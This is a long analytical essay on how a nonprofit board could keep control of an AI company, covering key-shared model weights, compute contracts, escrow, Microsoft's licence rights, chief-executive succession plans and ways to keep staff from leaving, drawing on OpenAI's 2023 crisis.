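| Management and the whole board | 4 | Unlocked | Unlocked |

When three shares are needed and the board and management disagree, the agent decides. If it sides with management, they can unlock the weights and the board can't stop them. The agent therefore has as much power with one share as the board has with two. Management also doesn't need the agent if one of the board's two people changes sides, as Sutskever did in 2023.

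Requiring four shares gives the board a veto, because management and the agent have only three between them. But it also gives management a veto, so the board could not hand the weights to anyone else against management's wishes. Accidentally losing two shares would also lock the weights for good, whereas with a threshold of three it would take the loss of three shares.

AI companies already use a simpler version of this idea against thieves and rogue employees. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model. As far as its announcement shows, both could be employees who answer to management, so the rule would not restrain management.

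Withholding the board's shares of the key also would not stop copies of the model that are already running. Encryption protects the stored weights, but servers have to decrypt them and load them into their chips' memory to run the model, and can then go on answering customers without the key. Whoever controls the servers may also be able to save an unencrypted copy, and the machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key.

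Newer chips offer a partial remedy because they can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip and its own memory. A company could program its servers to require fresh permission from the board every 24 hours, so the board could stop the running copies by refusing to renew it. But this would only work in data centres that management had set up this way. Staff could also use the model's answers to help train a new model, and the key that encrypts the original weights would not lock the new ones.

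### Holding the compute contract

A nonprofit could contract directly with the cloud supplier for computing capacity and pass it on to the company, under an agreement that let the nonprofit suspend the supply. But the nonprofit would struggle to pay for it. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Microsoft (2025). That is more than the Foundation's entire stake in OpenAI was worth in March 2026. A supplier would want the company to guarantee payment, and the company would then want control of the capacity.

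OpenAI's nonprofit has been a party to such a contract. When Microsoft agreed in 2019 to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its only cloud supplier, both the nonprofit and the company signed, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Both also signed the 2021 amendment. This didn't help the directors in 2023, when Microsoft, their supplier, was offering to hire their staff.

A small reserved share is more realistic. The supplier could owe, say, 1% of the capacity directly to the nonprofit, which would have its own accounts and passwords. The board's analysts could then rerun safety tests without asking management for machines, if they also had the weights. This would help the board check management's claims, but the share would be too small to train a competing model, so it would give the board little power over staff who wanted to leave.

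The board would need its own contract with the compute supplier, because a promise from management is too easy to break. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing resources to the team working on the safety of future AI, but the team had no contract of its own to enforce. In an open letter, Not for Private Gain accuses OpenAI of breaking that promise.

### Leaving a copy with an escrow agent

Businesses that buy specialised software worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave them with a program that nobody can repair. Many therefore ask the supplier to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, a neutral firm that hands over the code if the supplier fails. An AI company could adapt the arrangement:

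1. The company deposits the weights, the code that runs them and the instructions, and adds each new model as it finishes it.
2. The agent starts the model on separate machines to check that the deposit is complete.
3. The contract lists the events that entitle the board to a release, such as management sending the weights to another company without permission.
4. If the board reports such an event, management has a few days to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute.
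5. The agent gives the deposit to a recipient named in the contract, perhaps a university, a government laboratory or another AI company.

The arbitrator would need events that are easy to verify. "Half the technical staff resign within 30 days" would work, while "management abandons the mission" could take months to argue. Even a simple dispute might take longer to settle than the crisis lasts.

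Escrow creates an extra copy but leaves management with its own, so it is useless to a board that wants to stop a dangerous model. The extra copy also gives thieves another target. Escrow could help a board that expects to lose its staff and wants someone else to continue the work. In 2023 OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about a merger, and OpenAI's charter commits it to assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. A deposit in escrow would have given the directors something to offer besides a company whose staff were about to leave. The recipient would still have needed a great deal of compute and people who understood the model.

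### Microsoft's rights to the same technology

All four designs assume that people who leave can't get the technology elsewhere. OpenAI's staff could have got it at Microsoft, which had a licence to use it. In July 2019 Microsoft got a one-year exclusive right to sell products based on one OpenAI model. The two companies expanded Microsoft's rights in 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. During the crisis that November, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

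The terms of October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including the weights, the design of the models, and the code for running and adjusting them. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In describing these terms, Microsoft did not say whether it keeps its own copy of the weights. But it runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so a key-sharing scheme that left Microsoft out would not cover every copy.

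The AGI exception had been the closest thing OpenAI's board had to an asset outside Microsoft's reach. Under the old terms, the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no right to the technology after that. New terms in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to include post-AGI models and products. They also required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the question alone.

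Until early 2026, a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI could have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Willison (2026), who collected the successive wordings of the AGI clause, notes that on 27 February the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone.

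The April terms kept the licence for models and products in force until 2032 but made it non-exclusive. In principle, this makes it easier for OpenAI to license them to the Foundation too. OpenAI can also now sell all its products through any cloud company, and it had already planned to use a lot of Amazon's computing capacity. A custody scheme would have to work at each additional company that runs the models.

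Moving the technology to the Foundation now would not undo Microsoft's rights, because a new owner of patents or copyrights generally has to honour existing licences. If the Foundation then ended OpenAI's licence in a dispute, the staff could move to Microsoft and keep working with the same models.

### Threats that a board could carry out

Even without Microsoft, management might not believe that a board would ever end the company's licence. Suppose the directors think that releasing a certain model would do harm equivalent to $20 billion, and blocking the release would cost $5 billion. Ending the licence would also prevent the release, but it would destroy $150 billion of value, much of it money that the Foundation would have spent on its mission. Management could ignore a threat to end the licence, because the directors wouldn't give up $150 billion to prevent $20 billion of harm, but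 it would have to take seriously a threat to block the release.

A threat of total revocation is therefore credible only when the directors expect a catastrophe. Revocation would also cut off hospitals, schools and businesses that had nothing to do with the dispute, and the board would have to defend that publicly.

Investors, lenders and customers would protect themselves in advance. A bank that finances a data centre could insist that the licence continue until the company has repaid the loan, even if the company breaks the board's conditions. A large customer could demand a year's notice. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had done so on condition that it change. The lawyers were arguing for those changes, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But a foundation that could shut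 down the whole company would probably frighten investors more. After enough concessions, the board might never be able to revoke the licence.

Narrower powers avoid much of this because the rest of the business keeps running. The safety committee already has the legal power to halt a release, and the company could build the same rule into its servers by having them accept a new model only if it carries the committee's digital signature. Existing models would keep working. Management could order engineers to disable the check, but the engineers would have to do it knowingly and would leave evidence for a court.

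A board could also control transfers of the weights by requiring one of its key shares for any copy that leaves the approved data centres, and the company could limit how fast data leaves. At 10 megabytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours to copy, which gives someone time to notice. The plan that OpenAI's lawyers described in 2025 would have required the nonprofit's consent to a sale of the company. Copying the weights is not a sale of the company, so a consent rule would have to cover copying explicitly.

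Neither of these powers would stop staff from joining a partner that already has the technology. To limit what the partner could do with those staff, the board would need a clause in the partner's contract. For example, the clause could bar Microsoft, for six months after the board dismisses a chief executive, from using OpenAI's technology in projects run by people who had just left OpenAI, while letting it continue to serve existing customers. Microsoft would want something in return. It has renegotiated its terms with OpenAI at least four times since 2019, and the nonprofit could have asked for such a clause each time. Without another renegotiation, Microsoft's current rights will last until 2032.

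## What would a plan for replacing the chief executive have to contain?

Someone must run the company on the day the board dismisses the chief executive, whatever powers or assets the board has. In November 2023, OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives within three days, and neither defended the dismissal.

Ordinary succession planning takes years. Directors agree on what the next chief executive should be able to do, give promising managers jobs that test them, and compare them with outside candidates. The current chief executive usually helps, because he knows the candidates best. An emergency succession plan is much shorter and names who takes over immediately if the chief executive dies, falls ill or leaves without warning. The New York Stock Exchange requires most companies it lists to publish guidelines that cover both. For nonprofits, Tim Wolfred's handbook *Building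 Leaderful Organizations* (2008) includes a template for naming a stand-in and backups, setting out the stand-in's authority, and listing the people the board's chair should notify.

Nvidia's sudden change of chief executive in November 2026 looked orderly. The chipmaker's board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, on 11 November and disclosed it the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, who had been at the company since 2013, became interim chief executive, and a director who had served for 33 years became the board's first chair. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that Kress called a company meeting for the following week. Huang also left the board, so Kress did not have to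 run the company with her predecessor as a director.

### When the chief executive wants to stay

A board planning a contested dismissal can't rely on the chief executive's help. He may have hired the possible successors and set their pay. If he sits on the board, he can normally read the plan. A possible successor whom the directors approach in secret also has a reason to tell him, because he may keep his job and resent anyone who kept quiet.

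Sutskever had doubted Altman for a year, which left time to prepare. But Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that the directors told almost nobody beforehand, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

The directors had some reason to be cautious. Suppose each person they approach has a 5% chance of warning the chief executive, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if they approach three people, and about 40% if they approach ten.

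A board can reduce this risk by preparing most of the plan openly. The name of the stand-in, the bank signatories and the list of people to call are the same whether the chief executive has had a stroke or lost the board's confidence. The whole board, including the chief executive, can approve these parts every year. Only the evidence against the chief executive and the draft explanation for the removal need to stay with a committee of outside directors and its law firm.

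The stand-in's consent is harder to get openly, since someone who would step in during an illness may refuse to replace a colleague whom the board has fired. Each year, the committee could ask every senior candidate whether they would serve if the board had dismissed the chief executive, and whether they would say publicly that they accepted its decision. Asking routinely reveals little about the board's intentions. Some candidates will say yes and later change their minds, but learning of a refusal does little harm when the board isn't considering a dismissal.

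### Why both interim appointments failed

On paper, Mira Murati was a good choice. She knew the company and its staff, and she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. But Field reports that Toner testified Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. When the board issued a statement that Sunday defending its decision, Murati, who had by then rehired Altman, apparently told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that she would not put her name to it.

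Murati, by contrast, testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that their handling of Altman's dismissal caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She also said her complaints about him were entirely about management.

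Toner believes Murati's support could have made the decision legitimate, while Murati believes the decision was wrecking the company. Both have reputations to protect, and nobody can test what the staff would have done if Murati had backed the board. But the directors seem to have assumed that someone with serious complaints about her boss would also want him gone.

Emmett Shear, by contrast, owed Altman nothing, but the staff didn't know him. Sutskever told them on Sunday night that Shear would take over, according to Fortune (2023). Just before midnight, VentureBeat reports, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new team at Microsoft. So when Shear started work, most of his staff were about to receive job offers from Microsoft. The employees also listed the decision to replace Murati among the grievances in their letter.

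The directors had not convinced Shear either. He threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. After about 72 hours in the job, he said he was "deeply pleased" by Altman's return, Chloe Taylor (2023) reported in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*.

The directors had also asked Altman to support an interim chief executive. He agreed during the call in which they fired him but turned against them within hours, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

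### The parts of a workable plan

Wolfred's template names a first and a second backup, in case the stand-in can't serve. In a contested dismissal, the second should not share the first's loyalties. If the first is a senior executive, the second could be an outside director who has run a company. Both should have agreed privately to serve for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and should see the evidence before they accept. If the directors had shown Shear their file on Saturday, they would at least have known whether it persuaded him.

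The template also gives an interim chief executive the full authority of a permanent one. That makes sense during an illness, but at OpenAI it would have let the interim chief executive rehire the man the board had just fired. A plan for a contested dismissal should reserve a few decisions for the board, such as reinstating the chief executive, settling claims with him, or sending model weights to another company.

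The stand-in also needs to be able to run the company from the first hour. At least two people besides the chief executive should already be able to approve payments, manage the cloud accounts, and send a message to all staff. The company can justify this as ordinary protection against illness or a lost password. When the dismissal takes effect, the security team would need a signed resolution specifying whose access to end, because engineers may reasonably refuse to lock out a chief executive based only on a phone call.

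The evidence file should list incidents together, in date order. By Toner's account, in Fortune (2024), Altman always had a convenient excuse when the directors raised a concern. One excuse can be reasonable, but a dated list of 12 incidents is harder to explain away. Counsel should check each incident and mark which ones the board can disclose.

The board would need separate statements for the public, staff and business partners, all giving the same reason for the change. Each statement should say who is in charge and when people will hear more. The staff version should also answer questions about pay and share sales, which matter more to many employees than the board's reasoning.

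The directors also need to plan the order of their calls. If a director calls the largest partner before the vote, the partner can warn the chief executive. After the vote, the directors could take an hour to call the senior managers, the main computing supplier and the largest investors, then address the staff before the press release goes out. A listed company has less freedom, because US rules restrict what it may tell selected shareholders before it tells the public. It could still call a supplier that had agreed to keep the news confidential.

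The last part of the plan is a rule for reversing the decision, which templates written for a chief executive's illness don't need. Early on the Monday, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If the directors were sending that message, they were asking the staff to accept a new leader while negotiating with the old one. They could have agreed in advance to reconsider only after the investigation reported, and only if it disproved the main allegations.

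The directors should privately decide in advance how much damage they would accept. Otherwise they will make that choice when they are exhausted and under threat of lawsuits. Publishing a threshold, such as half the staff resigning, would be unwise because anyone organizing a petition would then know how many signatures to collect.

### An illustration of the first 72 hours

The right-hand column below is invented. It assumes that OpenAI's directors had prepared all these parts and found a senior executive willing to defend the dismissal.

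| When | What happened in 2023 | What could have happened with a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday, before the vote | The board had not secured Murati's public support | The stand-in reads the file and agrees to defend the decision; a second person is ready |
| Friday, first hour | Microsoft learns minutes before the public; the announcement gives no example | Directors call Microsoft and senior managers after the dismissal takes effect; the announcement gives one confirmed example |
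| Friday, hours 2 to 12 | Brockman and three others quit, and rumours fill the gap | The stand-in and a director answer questions from staff and explain what will happen to their share sale |
| Saturday | Investors press for Altman's return, and talks begin | The board replies that it will reconsider when its law firm reports in three weeks |
| Sunday | The board replaces Murati with Shear; Microsoft prepares to hire Altman | The same stand-in remains in charge; Microsoft may still make its offer |
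| Monday, by hour 72 | Hundreds of employees threaten to leave | Some employees still threaten to leave, but nobody can say how many |

With the plan, employees who were unsure about Altman would have had a leader and a reason to wait. But the plan could not have made Microsoft withdraw its offer, put the board in control of the share sale, or made Altman less popular. The evidence might not have persuaded people who cared mostly about keeping the company together.

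Perhaps no senior executive would have agreed to serve. If so, the directors would have learned on Thursday what they instead learned over the weekend, and could have suspended Altman, negotiated limits on his authority, or waited. They feared losing their majority if they waited. Even so, a plan is useful if it shows a board that it isn't ready to dismiss anyone.

### How companies fare after a change of chief executive

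Many boards have not made even a basic succession plan. In 2010 the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance surveyed about 140 chief executives and directors in North America. More than half said their company could not immediately name a successor if needed, and boards spent an average of two hours a year on succession. Nonprofits were worse prepared. In a 2017 survey by BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, only 27% had a written succession plan. Both surveys relied on people willing to answer, and practice may have improved since.

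It is less clear whether a board should choose an insider. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) compared the accounting results of large US companies that changed chief executive between 1971 and 1994 with those of similar companies. Results tended to worsen before the change and improve after it, and they improved more under outsiders. But boards tend to hire an outsider when they want to change direction, and most of these companies had time to search. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether an outsider could keep a company intact through the first few days of a sudden change.

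Interim appointments look riskier. *The Use of an Interim CEO during Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) found that companies using an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail in the long run, especially when the interim was someone other than the board's chair. Companies in trouble are more likely to need an interim, which may explain part of the result. The paper itself treats interim appointments as a remedy for poor planning. OpenAI could not have appointed its chair as interim, because the chair was Brockman, who quit in support of Altman.

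Evidence on whether losing a founder harms a company is mixed. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide compared young Norwegian companies whose founder had died with similar companies whose founder had not. Sales fell by about 60% on average, so losing a founder can severely damage a small company. At larger US companies, Johnson and colleagues found in 1985 that share prices tended to rise after a founder's sudden death, perhaps because investors thought the founder had stayed too long. Deaths are useful to researchers because boards do not choose their timing, but studies of them can't show what happens when a dismissed founder hires away the staff.

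Investors thought Huang mattered to Nvidia. The shares fell 8.2% on the day of the announcement, and the company had lost more than $550 billion in value since its board began investigating, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia After Huang*. The Vanguard USA cites a loss of more than $855 billion, measured from an earlier date to a low point in the day's trading. Both figures reflect worries about the investigation as well as the loss of a founder. If a mission-guarding board dismissed a founder for cause, investors would probably react to both as well.

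### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Neither company appears to have published an emergency succession plan or named a stand-in. This is weak evidence that they have none, because companies usually keep the names private.

Altman told Forbes that he ultimately wants to hand OpenAI over to an AI system (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). This long-term goal doesn't help a board that needs a new chief executive right away.

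A smaller absence at OpenAI shows how quickly the list of possible stand-ins can change. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran the division that deploys OpenAI's products, took sick leave. Brockman took over her product duties, and three other executives, including the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, covered the business side, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. By late August both Simo and Dresser were out and Brockman was running the company day to day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, a newsletter relaying a report by The Verge. A plan that relied on Dresser in April would have been out of date four months later, so the board would have to update the plan after every senior departure, not just once a year.

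Brockman would be an obvious stand-in if Altman fell ill, but a much riskier choice if the board dismissed Altman, because Brockman resigned within hours the last time it did so. The board therefore needs a different candidate in case of a dismissal, and the departures of 2026 have left it fewer people to choose from.

Anthropic has a similar problem. Its president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She could provide continuity if he became ill, but the directors could hardly ask her to lead planning for his dismissal. The directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could assign that planning to a committee that excludes her and prepare an outside director to chair the board.

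Several people share control of Anthropic, which should make an ordinary succession easier. Its seven co-founders will decide by majority how to vote their special share, which carries 50.1% of general votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each continuing founder has one vote in that decision, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So if the board dismissed one founder, the others would still have to decide whether to support the replacement. Departures also affect who controls the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. A succession plan there should record how each founder's departure would change the votes.

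### Could the plan itself start a fight?

A known successor may become impatient, and those passed over may leave. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt as its next chief executive in 2000, the other two internal candidates soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. Such losses would badly hurt an AI company, because its rivals are eager to hire the same people. The board can reduce these risks by choosing a stand-in who has agreed not to seek the permanent job. Such a person has less to gain from a vacancy, though staff may take a temporary leader less seriously.

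A plan can also look like a threat. A chief executive who discovers that the directors have asked his deputy about taking over will reasonably assume that they want to replace him. The usual reply is that reviewing the plan every year makes the subject routine, and US securities regulators have treated succession planning as a key function of boards since 2009. This reply is convincing for the part of the plan that would also be used if the chief executive fell ill. If that part leaks, a journalist learns only that the finance chief would stand in for him.

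An annual routine works less well for the evidence and the draft explanation, because a file headed "reasons to dismiss the chief executive" would look hostile even if it were updated every year. The committee could instead review the chief executive's performance annually, keeping dated notes of what he told the directors and what later proved true. He would know about the review and could respond to its criticisms. If the directors eventually lost confidence in him, counsel could assemble much of the evidence from those notes within a few days, and fewer people would need to know in advance.

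## What could keep staff from leaving with a dismissed chief executive?

An interim chief executive can lead only the staff who stay. A court may order someone to hand over a building or a patent, but US courts won't order an employee to keep working. John Moore's *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell human capital, the economists' term for people's skills.

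Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, analyzed how a founder's ability to quit affects lending to his company. Suppose the company is worth $100 million with him and $40 million without him, and an investor has lent it $70 million. The founder can threaten to quit unless the investor accepts less, because the investor could recover only $40 million without him. He can't credibly promise never to do this, so investors limit what they lend. A mission-guarding board has a similar problem with staff, because it can insist on a decision only as long as they would rather accept it than leave.

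Owning a company doesn't guarantee control of it. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that power can also come from access to a critical resource, meaning something the business can't do without. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), they give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Its institutional investors disliked its direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

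*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) uses the example of a watchmaker with two managers, Pietro and Ram, to show why people follow their boss. The town has room for only one watchmaking business, so the team that can make more watches wins. The watchmaker can make 1 unit alone, and a manager who steals her technique can make 0.75. If both managers report to her, neither can beat her. But if Ram reports to Pietro, he learns to work only with Pietro and has to follow him out. Together they make 1.5 units to her 1, and she loses her business.

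OpenAI in 2023 was closer to the second arrangement, because the staff reported to Altman and hardly knew the outside directors. The board was also weaker than the watchmaker, since it could build nothing alone. The example fits less well in one respect, because OpenAI's researchers could train models without Altman but not without one another, so a lot depended on whether enough of them would move together.

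### One employee's choice

The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, the share sale seemed to depend on Altman's return, and almost everyone signed the letter. *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023) reports that almost 95% had signed by Monday afternoon.

Suppose an OpenAI employee has unsold shares that would bring $2 million in the planned sale, and she loses them if she leaves. All amounts in this example are invented.

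| Outcome | Value to her | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman returns | $2.0 million | The sale goes ahead at the agreed price |
| New chief executive, most colleagues stay | $1.2 million | The sale is late and the price is lower |
| New chief executive, most colleagues leave | $0.1 million | The company is almost worthless |
| She moves to Microsoft | $1.0 million | Microsoft's stock replaces half of what she gives up |

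Signing the letter is easy because it commits her to nothing and makes the best outcome more likely. Choosing whether to stay is harder if the board refuses to give in. If p is the chance that most of her colleagues leave, staying is worth 1.2(1 − p) + 0.1p, or 1.2 − 1.1p, in millions of dollars. That is less than Microsoft's $1 million once p is above 18%.

So the employee would leave if she saw even a one-in-five chance that the others would, although she would be better off if everyone stayed. Once 95% of her colleagues have signed, she will put the chance much higher. Employees with no strong opinion of Altman therefore had a reason to join the revolt.

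### Promises not to compete or recruit

If Microsoft had not been hiring and her next-best job were worth $600,000, she would stay until p reached 55%. A board would therefore like to keep staff from taking jobs elsewhere, but the law makes this difficult.

A board can't use non-compete agreements to keep staff in California, which has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the state has also rejected agreements that employees signed elsewhere. Silicon Valley grew up under this rule. Rajan and Zingales describe how Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel, and took knowledge and employees with them. Trade-secret law still forbids departing staff to take code or model weights, but Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

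Antitrust law restricts what companies can promise each other about hiring. If two companies that compete for staff simply agree not to hire from each other, US authorities treat the agreement like price-fixing, which is illegal whatever the reason and can be a crime. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over promises not to approach each other's employees. Four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the employees.

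Courts are more lenient when the promise is part of a genuine collaboration and goes no further than it reasonably needs to. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted a staffing agency's promise not to solicit the employees of another agency it worked with. OpenAI and Microsoft do collaborate, but a judge might ask why their collaboration requires a clause to stop staff from following a dismissed chief executive. California's courts can also refuse to enforce overly broad clauses. In 2007 one refused to enforce a client's promise not to hire a consulting firm's employees, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for that client.

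A promise would have a better chance if it lasted 60 or 90 days, covered only people who had worked with Microsoft, and stopped Microsoft from inviting them to join but not from hiring any who applied. A limit on using OpenAI's technology in projects run by people who had recently left OpenAI would probably be easier to defend, because it would leave everyone free to change jobs.

Other employers would remain. During the crisis the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

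### Share sales that go ahead whoever is in charge

A board could try to keep employees' payouts from depending on the chief executive staying. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that they could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each. A contract could require such a purchase every year, whoever is chief executive.

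Suppose OpenAI had been obliged to buy 20% of the shares held by the employee in the example above, at the agreed price. She would have $400,000 in cash in every outcome. Altman's return would be worth $640,000 more to her than a new chief executive with most of the staff in place, rather than $800,000 more. But if Microsoft replaced half the value of her remaining shares, she would still leave once p passed 18%, because she would keep the cash if she left.

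A guaranteed share sale would give an OpenAI employee less reason to sign a letter calling for Altman's return, but it would not make her less likely to leave. If she could sell all her shares, she would have no financial reason to want him back, and no shares to keep her at the company. An outside buyer would also want a lower price, or the right to withdraw if the chief executive left. If the company bought the shares itself, it might have to find the cash during a crisis.

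A stock-market listing solves part of this problem. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Once any ban on insider sales ends, its employees can sell on the exchange without anyone arranging a deal. They would still lose money if a dismissal lowered the share price, but a lower price is easier to accept than a cancelled sale. OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, so its staff still depend on sales that the company arranges.

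### Vesting and retention awards

Employees usually earn their shares over several years (vesting) and lose the unvested part if they quit. Rajan and Zingales describe delayed vesting as "additional glue" for a company whose main asset is its people. California allows this forfeiture, and in 2009 the state's Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the unvested shares of an employee who had resigned. But a company generally can't take away shares just because someone joins a competitor, since that would work like an agreement not to compete.

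Management can weaken vesting by letting everyone's shares vest early, so the board should have to approve any such change. The board can't stop a rival from replacing what staff lose by leaving. In 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay.

A retention award would pay employees extra to stay. For example, a trust could hold enough cash to pay $500,000 to every employee who was still at the company a year after the board dismissed a chief executive. The trustee would make the payments, so neither a returning chief executive nor a bankrupt company could cancel them. Staying would then be worth $(1.7 − 1.1p) million to the employee above, and she would leave only if p exceeded 64%. If Microsoft were also not hiring, she would have no financial reason to leave, even if she were certain that everyone else would.

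For 750 people, the award would cost $375 million. The trust should pay at the end of the year, not at the start, because California has banned most contracts signed since January 2026 that make workers repay money if they quit. The company would probably have to fund the award, since charities may not use their assets to enrich private individuals.

A rich competitor could offset the award by offering another $500,000, and money may not be enough, as Circon found with its salespeople. The award would also give employees a reason to hope for a dismissal. Paying it after any change of chief executive, including a retirement, would make it look less like a bribe but cost more.

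### Giving staff a voice before the dispute

Paul Washington of the Conference Board, a research group for companies, told Hood and colleagues that OpenAI might have avoided the letter if its employees had known more about who held power and how they used it. Charan, in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, urges boards to settle disputes with key staff early and calls non-competes a "band-aid". Neither offers evidence that these steps work in a real revolt, but talking to staff takes little effort.

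Rajan and Zingales argue that Saatchi & Saatchi's directors should have helped decide who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, so that fewer relationships ran through one man. Similarly, the directors of an AI company could approve the heads of its research teams and meet them several times a year without the chief executive, who might reasonably think the board was building support against him. Directors who know little about the technology could also make bad appointments.

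Employees could have their own director, as they do at large German companies, where their representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board. Such a director could tell the other directors how staff would react to a dismissal, but might also warn the chief executive that one was planned. An insider can also misjudge the staff, as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, did when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

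A secret advisory vote might be more useful. The board could promise to publish its main evidence within 30 days of a dismissal and then ask staff whether they accept the decision. Staff would have a reason to wait before leaving, and the ballot would show what they think when colleagues can't see their answers. If the vote were binding, employees with shares at stake would choose the chief executive. The company would also have to keep any permanent staff council away from pay and working conditions, because US labour law forbids employers to run staff organisations that deal with management on those subjects.

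### Staff as the board's allies

Some employees already want stronger oversight. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to consider their argument for keeping the nonprofit in control. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote directly to its Safety and Security Committee.

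These groups are far smaller than the 750 who signed for Altman, and most signatories of the first two letters had already left their companies. The employees most likely to support a board may be gone before it needs them, and each departure leaves a workforce more likely to side with management. Anthropic's seven founders all used to work at OpenAI. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

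Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, but that vote may not help its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic rights and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, reported plans for employee shares to break ties on some corporate issues. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trustees need to win the employees' confidence before any dispute with the founders.

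### Is a revolt evidence that the board was wrong?

Unlike outside directors, employees see their leaders every day. When almost 95% of staff reject a dismissal, including two of the people whose complaints led to it, the board should seriously consider whether it has made a mistake. Charan thinks OpenAI's directors showed flawed judgement. The usual reply is that the staff owned valuable shares, as Time points out.

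How much the reply matters depends on how often staff would revolt against a justified dismissal. Suppose the directors initially see a 50% chance that they were wrong, and staff would revolt against 90% of mistaken dismissals. If staff had nothing to gain and would revolt against only 10% of justified ones, a revolt should raise the directors' estimate to 90%. If fear of losing a share sale, together with an open job offer, would make staff revolt against 60% of justified ones, the estimate should rise only to 60%. Guaranteeing the share sale could therefore also help the board learn more from a protest, because staff would have less to lose.

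OpenAI's employees had also seen almost none of the evidence against Altman. They could judge the announcement, the silence after it and the board's choice of two interim leaders in three days. Their revolt is therefore better evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly than that Altman should have stayed. Employees can also judge whether a dismissal will damage the company better than they can judge whether it will make people outside the company safer.

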